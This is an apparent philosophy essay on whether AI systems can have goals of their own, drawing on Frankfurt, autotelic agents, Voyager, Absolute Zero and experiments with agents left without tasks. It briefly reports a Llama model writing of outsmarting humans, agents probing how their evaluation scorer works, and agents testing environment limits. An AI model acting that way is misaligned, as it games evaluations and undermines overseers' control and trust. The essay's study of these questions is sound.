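Enactivists can reject the first premise. A bacterium needs sugar because of the kind of thing it is, not because it chose to value sugar, and Jaeger says nobody told it to stay alive. This is a better account of what makes a goal a simple creature's own, because it doesn't require the creature to have made itself from nothing. But the cell got its organisation from a parent cell and its receptors from selection. If an inherited goal can belong to a cell, an enactivist needs a reason why a goal that engineers installed can't belong to a machine.

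The best reason to count a cell's goal as its own, but not a program's, is probably that evolution doesn't want anything. The cell's goal was never anyone else's, while the program's goal was its designer's first. But people can also have goals that were someone else's first. A couple might have a daughter because they want someone to take over their vineyard, and bring her up to love it. She does, and runs it brilliantly. Her parents had that goal before she did, but it now seems to be as much her own as any person's goals are.

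### Frankfurt on endorsing a desire

Harry Frankfurt's account of desire explains how the vineyard can be the daughter's own goal. In a 1971 article, he distinguished ordinary desires from desires about which desires to act on. He described two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, but takes the drug anyway. The other is glad to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Only the second addict has made the craving his own. On this view, a desire is a person's own if they endorse it, wherever it came from.

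Endorsing a desire is itself a kind of desire, which might need endorsing in turn, so the regress could start again. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop once someone has considered what they want and is satisfied with it. That seems right about most people, who never get beyond two or three levels.

Manipulation is a harder problem. Suppose a hypnotist makes a man love collecting stamps and also makes him glad that he does. Frankfurt accepts that the desire is now the man's own, but many philosophers find this hard to believe. We could also require that the man be able to give up the desire if he thought carefully about it, including how he came to have it, and didn't like what he found. If he could and he carries on collecting, it seems fair to call the hobby his, but not if the hypnotist has also made him unable to reconsider.

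A goal is one's own if it lasts, if one can assess it in light of the other things one cares about, and if that assessment affects whether one keeps it. This definition avoids the regress because it doesn't matter that those other concerns also came from somewhere. The cook and the daughter with the vineyard meet this standard, but a bacterium doesn't.

Even this weaker kind of ownership may not be necessary for intelligence. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", someone who follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one it is. He says a wanton can be excellent at reasoning, including about how to get what he wants.

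A machine could meet the weaker standard in principle, because the standard doesn't require genes or metabolism and allows the goal to come from someone else. A chatbot doesn't meet the standard just by saying that it endorses its goals. If it agrees that it flatters people too much but flatters them just as much the next day, its reflection hasn't changed its goals.

Some training does connect the two. Barandiaran and Almendros describe Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers, so its criticism changes how it behaves later. But the model only applies the principles. It would come much closer to what the cook does if it could also use the other principles to judge one of them wrong, and stop following that one from then on. People would still have written the model's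 first principles, but the cook didn't write her own first principles either.

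## Programs built to set their own goals

Some engineers have tried to build programs that set their own goals, without waiting for a machine that maintains itself or judges its own principles. These programs choose what to practise, and most use a reward for learning to help them choose.

### Rewards for learning something

In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two students doing the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for a good grade. In machine learning, the term means a reward that a program computes from its own learning or surprise. Sutton wanted to add such a reward for understanding one's environment.

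The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on such rewards since 1990. An early version rewarded prediction errors, so that a program would explore whatever it couldn't yet predict. But such a program might watch the static on a broken television forever, because the static is unpredictable.

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a program that is rewarded for improvement instead. The program records everything it observes and looks for regularities that let it store the record in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity is such a regularity for falling apples, because it is short and covers all of them. If the program finds a regularity that shrinks its record from 1,000 bits to 800, it gets a reward of 200. It can't compress static, and once it has compressed the view in a dark room almost completely, it has nothing left to improve. Neither brings further reward,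 so the program moves on, which Schmidhuber calls boredom.

He thinks the same drive motivates infants, composers and comedians. That is hard to test, but a program can use the reward even if he is wrong about people. He also says designers should "prewire" the drive, because a program that had to discover the value of curiosity would waste a lot of computing time. By the regress argument, this doesn't set the program apart from us, since evolution presumably prewired our curiosity too.

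### Agents that practise what they are getting better at

A curious program of this kind needn't have any particular goal. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) survey programs that do. They call an agent autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", if it is motivated to generate, pursue and master its own goals. Each goal has two parts: a description of what the agent should bring about and a function that scores its progress. For a robot arm, the description might be a position on a table, and the score might depend on how close a block is to that position at the end.

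The agent then repeats a loop:

1. It looks at its situation and picks a goal, such as moving the block to the left edge of the table.
2. It tries to reach the goal.
3. It scores the attempt with the goal's own function.
4. It uses the result to improve its skill and, in more advanced agents, to change how it describes, scores and chooses goals.

If a failed attempt leaves the block in the middle of the table, the agent can still use that attempt as a successful example of moving a block there.

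The agent needs a way to choose among its goals, and a popular one is learning progress. This was originally a measure of improving predictions. Colas and colleagues credit Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, and related work with applying it to what an agent can do. Suppose the arm has practised three goals and compares its recent success rate on each with its earlier one:

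| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: push a ball | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| B: stack two blocks | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| C: stack ten blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent mostly practises B, because it is already good at A and is not improving at C. It should still try C now and then, because stacking two blocks may be the first step towards stacking ten. Some agents also go back to a task when they get worse at it, for example if success at pushing the ball fell from 0.91 to 0.70.

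A simpler rule would be to choose goals of medium difficulty, but an agent that follows it can keep practising goals it cannot get better at. If one goal is to make a coin land heads up, the agent will succeed half the time however long it practises. The goal's difficulty stays medium even though the agent's learning progress is zero.

Measuring progress on each goal separately becomes impractical when there are thousands of goals. The language-model agent in *MAGELLAN* (2025) learns to predict its progress, even on goals it has never tried. It mastered every goal in the test environment Little-Zoo, where earlier methods failed unless experts gave them extensive knowledge, such as which goals belong together.

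Most of the agents in the survey choose from a range of goals that engineers defined in advance. The arm can pick any position on the table as its goal, but it can't set itself the goal of painting the table. A program called IMAGINE goes further by recombining phrases. An agent that knows "grow the plant" and "grasp the lamp" could set itself the goal "grow the lamp", which may be impossible. Children also invent goals like this when they play.

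Colas and colleagues apply the word "autotelic" generously. Agent57, a game-playing program, has a mechanism that adjusts how much the game's score counts relative to a reward for exploring. Its designers treated the mechanism as separate from the agent and never mentioned goals. Colas and colleagues say that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we count the mechanism as part of the agent. By the same method, we could group a cook with the family who hired her and truthfully say that the household sets its own goals, but the cook would have no more say over dinner than before.

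### Voyager in Minecraft

A language model can propose goals without any reward for learning. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-4 that played Minecraft, a game in which people explore a landscape, dig up materials and make tools. The game has no fixed storyline, so players have to decide what to do.

Voyager used GPT-4 to choose its next task. The prompt stated the ultimate goal, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and listed what the agent was carrying, what was nearby, and which tasks it had completed or failed. If the task was to make a stone shovel, GPT-4 wrote a short program to make one, and feedback from the game might show that the agent needed two more sticks. After each attempt, another instance of GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager saved the program for later use. If the task was still incomplete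 after four rounds of rewriting, Voyager requested a different one from GPT-4.

In 160 rounds Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents that Wang and colleagues tested. It took six rounds on average to make a wooden tool, while AutoGPT, another agent that used GPT-4, took 92. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one run out of three. The comparison favoured Voyager somewhat, because the other agents had been developed for text tasks and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to the game.

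Tests of Voyager's parts are more informative. When the researchers replaced its choice of tasks with a random one, it discovered 93 per cent fewer items. It also did worse with a list of tasks that people had designed, because the list couldn't take account of what the agent was carrying or where it was. So choosing tasks well contributed a lot to what Voyager achieved.

Much of the judgement probably came from people, though, because GPT-4's training text must have included a lot of advice from players. GPT-4 also made mistakes that an experienced player wouldn't, such as sometimes telling the agent to make a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game.

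### Absolute Zero

Voyager improved by saving programs, and GPT-4 itself didn't change. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single language model on tasks it creates itself. The model proposes coding exercises, tries to solve them, and learns from both proposing and solving.

Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one, so that 3 becomes 7. The model can set three kinds of exercise:

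- Given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 11, write the program.

Software that runs programs in the language Python works out the correct answers and checks the model's attempts. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To score the proposer, the system has the model attempt the new exercise several times. The proposer gets nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and otherwise it gets one minus the success rate. With eight attempts, the rewards are as follows:

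| Correct attempts | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 |

So the proposer earns the most reward for exercises the solver can only just manage. The formula is meant to favor exercises the model can learn from, but it measures difficulty rather than progress. Suppose a program scrambles a number so thoroughly that the solver can only guess the last digit. One lucky guess in eight would earn the proposer a reward of 0.875, even though the solver had nothing to learn. The goal of making a coin land heads up has the same problem.

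The name "Absolute Zero" means that this stage of training uses no human exercises. The starting models had already learned from a large amount of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues also supplied one example program, which returns its input, though they say the model could have started without it.

Their best-known result is for a version of the Qwen2.5 model with seven billion adjustable values, which its developers had specialised in code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on exercises that people had collected. But that rival had started from the general version of Qwen2.5. When we compare models with the same starting point, the picture is more mixed:

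| Starting model | Before training | After self-made exercises | Best after human-collected exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Models trained on human-collected exercises did better in two of three comparisons. The comparisons aren't perfectly controlled, because different teams trained the rival models and some used only coding or only mathematics exercises. Still, they give no general reason to think a model learns more from exercises it sets itself.

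Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the proposer's learning matters. When the general model still made up exercises but they stopped training it to propose better ones, its average after training was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. The full method had gained 7 points, so about four-fifths of the gain remained without the proposer's training. Variety mattered more, as the average fell to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw examples of past exercises, which it had instructions to differ from.

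### Successors in 2026

The strongest successor is hard to name because the newer systems train models for different things. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains them to search for information, and *G-Zero* (2026) trains them for open-ended text. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver. In Dr. Zero, the proposer earns less reward for easy questions as the solver improves, which encourages harder ones.

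Other systems use past results to decide which tasks to set next. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) introduces DiagEvo, which records the causes of repeated errors and writes new questions to target them. It also describes *SPADE* (2026), which stores earlier tasks with the skills they need and a measure of how far the solver fell short.

Answers are harder to check when Python can't do it. Agent0, an earlier system, treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so if the solver makes the same mistake in six attempts out of eight, the mistake is rewarded. A model can also improve only so far on questions it invents from what it already knows. SPADE notes in its survey of earlier work that one such system, R-Zero, stopped improving, and that a later system got further by drawing its questions from an outside store of knowledge.

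### Open-endedness

Such limits matter if we want a system that keeps making discoveries. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that any AI that outdoes every human at a wide range of tasks would have to be open-ended. They define this in terms of an observer who sees the things a system produces, one after another, and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. An open-ended system meets two conditions:

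- Novelty: for any t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on the way.
- Learnability: if t′ is later than t but earlier than T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more items makes the next ones easier to predict.

Suppose a Go player studies successive versions of AlphaGo as it trains and tries to predict the moves of later ones. After she has studied ten versions, her prediction error is 0.3 for version 20 and 0.5 for version 30, so the later version is more novel to her. After fifteen versions, her error for version 20 falls to 0.2, so she is learning. Television static fails the novelty condition, because a viewer who has learned that it is random has nothing new to discover. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random patterns fails the learnability condition, because studying the old patterns doesn't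 help the viewer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, even though DeepMind gave it the single goal of winning. They also want their definition to cover evolution, which has no goals. So even if superhuman intelligence has to be open-ended, it doesn't necessarily have to set its own goals. An oracle could count as open-ended if people kept bringing it harder questions and learned from its answers.

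They argue that a superhuman system would have to discover things no human knows, and that a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to teach it how. Drawing on Deutsch, they say it would have to form, test and improve its own explanations. In 2024 they also predicted that training larger models passively on existing data would soon stop bringing improvements.

That prediction is hard to check because developers didn't rely on passive data alone. They added reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which fits the claim that systems need to learn from experience, though people have often chosen the tasks. Astra disproved a conjecture posed by Erdős, so a system can produce new mathematics without choosing the problem. This doesn't refute Hughes and colleagues, because a proof in one field doesn't show superhuman ability across many.

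Nobody has shown that a program can stay open-ended indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world on tasks selected from 25 billion variants, with priority for those that offered the most to learn, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They also say that nobody knows how to direct an open-ended system towards an objective without making it less open-ended. Pinker would need a solution to this if he wanted a creative machine that never stops discovering things and still does as people ask.

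### Choosing tasks under a fixed objective

These programs choose among tasks as well as finding means and subgoals, like the cook after the family has told her only to keep the household well fed. But they don't revise their final goals. Voyager can look for sand before iron, but its prompt always includes the same instruction to discover diverse things. Absolute Zero's proposer can invent new exercises, but it can't switch to easy ones, because training will push it back towards whatever earns the reward.

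The most advanced autotelic agents learn their own scoring functions as well as their goals, which may make them seem closer to having their own desires. Some learn skills that lead to situations as different from each other as possible. A designer chose that aim, but such an agent might pursue it by setting goals that nobody specified, such as reaching the far corner of a maze. However, it can't develop its own preference for one corner.

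Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model in training wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and think such systems need oversight. If the model had then organised its behaviour around outsmarting people, that would be evidence of a new final goal, but one strange passage doesn't show that it had one.

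Whether choosing their own tasks made the programs more capable depends on the comparison. Voyager achieved far more with its own choices than with random ones. But most of the evidence suggests that self-chosen tasks mainly save human work. The earlier methods that MAGELLAN beat needed experts' knowledge, and Absolute Zero used no collected exercises but didn't consistently beat models that did. Absolute Zero may not save computing, because the model has to attempt each new exercise several times just to score the proposer.

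The strongest reason to expect more from self-made exercises is that people may one day be unable to write exercises hard enough for the best models. Zhao and colleagues found that larger coding models gained more from their method, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models of three, seven and fourteen billion adjustable values. They had no comparable models trained on human exercises at the smallest and largest sizes, so we can't tell whether the advantage of self-made exercises also grows with model size. AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself, is better evidence that a program can get past human level by making its own practice. But the practice it made consisted of stronger opponents, and its goal was always to win.

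None of this shows that choosing tasks is necessary for intelligence. Suppose two copies of a model end up with identical weights, one after setting its own exercises and the other after working through a textbook. They will handle any new problem equally well, and it would be odd to call only the first intelligent. Chollet, who cares about how efficiently a system acquires skills, could credit the first copy with good judgement about what to practise, but it could show the same judgement in pursuit of a goal someone else chose.

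## Language-model agents left without a task

Voyager and Absolute Zero chose tasks because their designers had built them to. Ordinary language models have no mechanism for choosing tasks, but they may have picked up aims of their own in training. Several researchers have tried to find out by leaving models running without a task.

### Eighteen runs with no assigned goal

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested six models. A chatbot normally stops once it has answered, so he ran each model in a loop that passed its last message from one cycle to the next as a private note to itself. The models could also store memories and write to a human operator, who usually didn't start conversations. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

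In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent using OpenAI's o3 started with how ants find routes by following scent trails. It proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, turned this into an algorithm and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it reasoned through the code instead and found four bugs.

In four runs the agents experimented on themselves. One agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes. In the other seven runs the agents philosophised about their own nature. One considered the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced, and decided that its identity was more like a jazz improvisation.

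The patterns differed by model:

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three runs per model is very few. Szeider also set the models' randomness low, which makes repetition more likely. But Grok showed all three patterns even with its randomness set to zero, so low randomness isn't the whole explanation. Szeider thinks the differences come from training, which seems to have given GPT-5 and o3 a strong bias towards finishing tasks. He thinks the talk about selfhood most plausibly comes from human writing.

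No agent asked for more capabilities or complained about its limits. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that agents left without orders will reveal a hidden wish for freedom, though ten cycles is a short time.

### Why "do what you want" is still a prompt

A language model produces text in response to other text, so an experimenter can't just remove the instructions and watch. Szeider told the agent in its prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. But he also told it that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, so an agent that then explored ant colonies was following its instructions.

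Developers have trained language models to follow instructions, so telling a model to do what it wants may produce the preference that the instruction seems to reveal. We can't assume that the model had tastes beforehand, as we can with a person.

People also need something to prompt them to act, such as hunger or a noise in the street, so a model's need for a prompt doesn't show that it has no desires. Seeing how much its behaviour changes when the prompt changes is more informative.

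### Agents that read the files and did nothing

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) ran a much larger experiment with ten models, many of them small. They made up records for four public services, including a city budget and a hospital's staffing plan. The records contained work that needed doing, such as reviews awaiting a decision. Only the agent could change the records, so no new event could prompt it to act.

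Three of the prompts were open-ended: "Do what you want," "You have no assigned task," and one that told the agent to explore and decide what to do. A fourth asked for a short summary of the files. Each of the 2,400 runs lasted up to 50 steps.

With the open-ended prompts, the agents read the records in 97 per cent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19 per cent. In about 80 per cent, they wrote no file and carried on until they reached the limit. When the prompt asked for a summary, they produced something in 86 per cent of runs.

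The models again differed a lot. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything under the open-ended prompts, while Apertus-8B did in 90 per cent of runs, although more than half of its runs ended with nothing but filler. Claude Sonnet 4 was in both this experiment and Szeider's. It wrote at great length about itself in his loop, but here it produced something in only about a third of its open-ended runs. The two studies measured different things, and neither is a sound basis on its own for calling Sonnet 4 driven or idle.

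Small changes in wording also affected the results. In the college scenario, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60 per cent of runs with one prompt. With two other prompts that meant the same thing, it did so in zero and 100 per cent of runs. The samples were small, and rewording had less effect on the kind of file each model tended to write than on how often it wrote one.

The agents' inactivity doesn't prove that they lacked desires, either. They had no way to ask anyone a question, and in about a third of the open-ended runs they wrote that they needed an instruction. A new employee with desires of their own might also spend the morning reading files if their manager said "do what you want" and left the building.

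Long-running agents may behave in much the same way. *OpenLife* (2026) describes agents that ran for many days among other agents and mostly reacted to messages. They started so little on their own that the developers changed the system, in part by removing instructions that discouraged autonomy.

### Thirty hours on an island

A stronger model did much more in a more interesting environment. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 copies of Claude Opus 4.7 for thirty hours, each controlling a body on its own simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each island reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes.

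The agents built towers, climbed hills and invented sports. One accidentally threw its ring into the sea, then laid out a heart of cubes as a memorial. Another checked its record of 50 juggling catches, found that the cube had never been in the air, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

They also learned things that were useful later. When Cloos and colleagues gave agents an hour to get as many objects as possible onto the highest point, the experienced ones averaged 10.3 and newcomers averaged 3.5. But the experienced agents had no advantage at building the tallest tower. One had wrongly written in its notes that it couldn't reliably stack cubes by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that claim.

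Cloos and colleagues think many of these activities were "pursued for their own sake". But each agent had a file containing the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily," and instructions in its system prompt to embody that persona. An agent that takes up bowling may only be following the description. Whenever an agent stopped, it was automatically sent a message with an instruction to continue. Some agents repeatedly answered with a single full stop, which the researchers classified as resting.

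The researchers also ran five agents without the persona file and with a shorter system prompt, which is the right way to separate the persona's influence from the model's. But this can't separate the model from its training, and Opus 4.7 had presumably learned about bowling and memorials from human text.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that today's agents explore randomly rather than out of curiosity. One of its requirements for curiosity is that an agent in an open-ended setting come up with its own predictions to test. At least one agent on the island did this. It noticed that cubes flew unusually far when it threw them in mid-jump, predicted that they would fly less far if it threw them while it was falling, and was right. Brainard could still say that the agent didn't care whether it was right, and the experiment doesn't settle that.

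### Choosing between tasks and outcomes

If a model wants things, its choices should be consistent. Anthropic tests this by asking its models to choose between pairs of tasks. *Task Preferences*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's published report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 3,600 made-up tasks. For all the models, how helpful, harmless and difficult a task seemed best predicted whether they chose it. Mythos Preview's choices had the strongest link with difficulty, and it was the first model to clearly prefer complex tasks that left it free to explore.

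Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so the first two results mainly suggest that the training worked. The preference for difficulty is more interesting. It could come from reinforcement learning on hard problems, but that is a guess.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked whether a model's choices between many different outcomes fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that represents how much the model prefers it. A standard way to find the numbers, which comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, allows for some randomness in each choice:

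P(A over B) = Φ(u(A) − u(B))

Here P is the probability of choosing A over B, u(A) and u(B) are the utilities, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the two utilities are equal, P is 0.5.

Suppose a model prefers a new park to a new library 84 per cent of the time, and a library to a car park 84 per cent of the time. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, each gap in utility is 1. The gap between the park and the car park must then be 2, and Φ(2) is about 0.98, so the model should choose the park over the car park about 98 per cent of the time. If it usually chooses the car park instead, its preferences are circular and no utilities will fit them. With hundreds of outcomes, researchers can check many predictions like this.

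Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices became more coherent as models became more capable. They take this as a sign that models develop values and don't merely parrot opinions. Coherence counts against the idea that a model repeats whatever opinion comes up first, but it doesn't show that the model wants anything, since a shop's price list is also coherent. A model could learn a coherent ranking from people, or work out what a sensible person would say, without being disposed to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

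The choices may also depend on how the researchers ask. Khan and colleagues, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), changed only the format of questions about cultural values, for example by reversing the answer scale. Every model's answers changed significantly, often by more than human cultures differ from each other. Khan and colleagues also found unstable preferences when they asked models to compare cover letters, a task that didn't mention values.

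These findings are compatible, because a model's answers could fit one utility function in one question format and a different function in another. People's answers also depend on how a survey words its questions, so some instability doesn't rule out desires. But if a preference changes whenever someone reverses the scale, there is little reason to think the model had it before the survey.

Models' descriptions of themselves are no steadier. Szeider had each of his six models rate how much conscious experience the agents seemed to have, and ratings of the same record could range from 1 to 9 out of 10. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41 per cent, but at between 15 and 35 per cent after it received various internal documents. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, he writes that he thinks that earlier model answered questions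 about its welfare as if it had been trained to answer them.

### Three theories of desire

Whether any of this amounts to desire depends on what a desire is. On the most widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think beliefs and desires require both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation, so the harder question is whether the models have dispositions to act.

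Kozachek and Srivastava's results show why it helps to look at actions as well as words. They also tried the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." GPT-4.1-mini mentioned at least one piece of outstanding work in 87 per cent of these runs but never did any of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on some in 87 per cent of its runs, though in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. So Sonnet 4.5 seems disposed to do such work, while GPT-4.1-mini could say what needed doing but, in that setting, was mainly disposed to keep reading.

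On this theory, some language models probably do have desires, most obviously to do what users ask. That conclusion is easy to reach, because a thermostat also has a disposition to act. A defender of the theory can say that desires must also combine with beliefs. Many agents meet this requirement, for example when they look for a different file because they have learned that the first one is out of date.

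The theory that Schroeder defends ties desire to learning from reward. Roughly, a girl wants praise if she represents it in a way that makes getting it drive this kind of learning, so she becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Reinforcement learning similarly makes a language model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. But a separate program usually calculates the reward, and the model may not represent it. And as Sutton complains, a model's weights usually don't change after release.

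The agents on the island learned by writing notes, without any change to their weights. But they mostly recorded how to do things, for example that throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes. Learning this seems closer to acquiring a belief than to having a desire.

On Schroeder's theory, a released model probably doesn't want anything because it no longer learns from rewards, although a model in training might. This may be a problem for the theory, since a man whose brain injury stopped him learning from rewards might still seem to want his lunch. Patrick Butlin's claim that supervised learning alone can't produce goals is less of an obstacle to saying that language models have goals, since developers now use reinforcement learning as well.

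On the third theory, a system has whatever desires best explain its behaviour, which is close to the view List and Sutton take from Dennett. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that we explain conversation between people this way. We say a woman asked about the train because she wanted to know when it left and thought the man at the desk could tell her.

If language models have no desires, something else has to explain their behavior as well as desires would. One suggestion is that they pass on human content, like libraries or photocopiers. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this idea up to a point, since even a new sentence can get its meaning from the human text behind it. But they think the idea has trouble explaining how a model can make up a name for something new. One agent on the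 island called its monument "Cathedral" and the cubes around it "sentinels". Nobody else had ever referred to those cubes, so it is hard to see how a human author could have connected the name to them. The connection would be easy to explain if the agent intended to name them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), by contrast, argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words would need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have such intentions. On their view, "sentinels" has no literal meaning when the agent writes it, however useful the word is to readers.

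The third theory's answer depends on the situation. We would naturally say that an agent fixing a bug wants the tests to pass. In one of Kozachek and Srivastava's runs, a model repeated the same actions for 50 steps and ended by rereading the file it had read in the first step. Saying that it wanted to reread the file would only restate what it did.

### The model as an actor

A rival reading is that the model plays a character. An actor playing Macbeth says he wants the crown, and his choices on stage are consistent, but he doesn't want to be king of Scotland. Similarly, a language model has learned to continue text by all kinds of people, and its developers have trained it to keep to one character, a helpful assistant. On this reading, the agents on the island were following instructions to play someone naturally curious and easily bored.

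Mallory (2023) suggests in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that people who talk to chatbots are engaging in a kind of make-believe. If so, the heart of cubes would be a memorial only within the story. But the towers did exist in the simulation, and what the agents learned about building them did help them later.

The comparison with an actor has a weakness. An actor has desires of his own, such as to get a good review, which explain why he is on stage. We don't know that a language model has anything like this behind the character. It might play the character without wanting to, and then the only desires we could find would be the character's.

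It may matter whose desires we are asking about. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, Mowshowitz says he thinks more about the welfare of the underlying model, whereas Anthropic concentrates on a particular instance or the assistant character. We could ask about the desires of each, too. The assistant may want to help, while the same network, given different instructions, plays a villain who doesn't.

Whether the model or the character it plays has the desire can matter little to someone dealing with the agent. If the character wants to tidy up and deletes a user's files, the user loses them either way. If training makes the model play the same character nearly every time, the character's aims are also stable dispositions of the model. The actor reading and the dispositional theory then predict much the same behaviour, and differ mainly on whether to call it wanting.

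### Subgoals that nobody asked for

METR reported in August 2026 that agents which had gone beyond their assigned evaluation seemed motivated mainly by understanding how its scorer worked. Nobody had asked them to do this. Their motivation resembles a self-generated desire, but it may not be one.

But nobody told the cook to get onions either. Knowing how a scorer works helps an agent get a high score, so an agent could try to find out purely as a means to the goal it was given. That subgoal would be dangerous, and the agent would have formed it by itself, but it would still depend on the assignment. To test whether the subgoal had become independent of the assignment, we could tell the agent that the evaluation was over and that its score no longer counted. If it believed this and stopped investigating the scorer, the investigation was only a means to a high score.

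If it carried on, we would have better evidence of a separate desire. Subgoals can turn into final goals in people. A man may start saving money to buy a house and end up loving the money so much that he never buys one. Something similar could happen in training. If studying the scorer has often led to reward, a model might become disposed to study scorers even when there is nothing to gain. On the dispositional theory, that would be a desire nobody intended the model to have.

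It would still be doubtful whether the desire was the model's own by the standard Frankfurt's account suggests. A disposition left over from training might be more like the craving of the addict who wants to stay clean. Some unrequested behaviour also depends heavily on the situation. Kozachek and Srivastava's agents tested the limits of their environment about 60 per cent less often when they had records to read than when they had a nearly empty folder. In a smaller trial with other wordings, one model went from about three such attempts per run to almost none. If the model had a lasting wish to get past the limits, changing the wording should have had less effect.

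So far, there is much better evidence that models choose consistently than that they have desires of their own. GPT-5 kept starting projects and Opus 4.1 kept turning to philosophy, but training probably gave them these habits, and nobody has shown that either model would defend its habit or give it up for a reason. One could test this by letting an agent on the island pursue a bowling project for a week, then replacing its persona file with one that describes someone who loves quiet and dislikes games. If the agent kept bowling, and could explain what it still liked about bowling in terms that predicted what it did next, it would be harder to attribute the desire to the persona file.

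## Assessing one AI system under each definition

GPT-6 Astra is a good system for testing the definitions because outsiders have tested it extensively since OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026. It also disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the original is better documented. Chollet's definition needs the most explanation, and it also led to a well-known test of whether a system can work out a goal it hasn't been told.

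### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A tourist who learns to order dinner in Hungarian in an afternoon shows more of it than one who needs a year, even if they end up ordering equally well. In simplified form, each task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

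- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised.
- Priors are the useful things it knew before it started on the task.
- Experience is the useful information it received while learning.

Suppose Ana and Ben become equally good at a new card game with a difficulty of 0.8. Both start with priors of 0.1, but Ana needs experience of 0.1 and Ben needs 0.7. Ana scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 4 and Ben scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 1. If Ana turns out to have played a very similar game for years, her priors might really be 0.7, which would lower her score to 1, the same as Ben's.

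The full formula also averages over many tasks, weighting each by how much we value it. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, the examiner decides what counts as success, so a system gets no credit for choosing its own goal.

### Games without instructions

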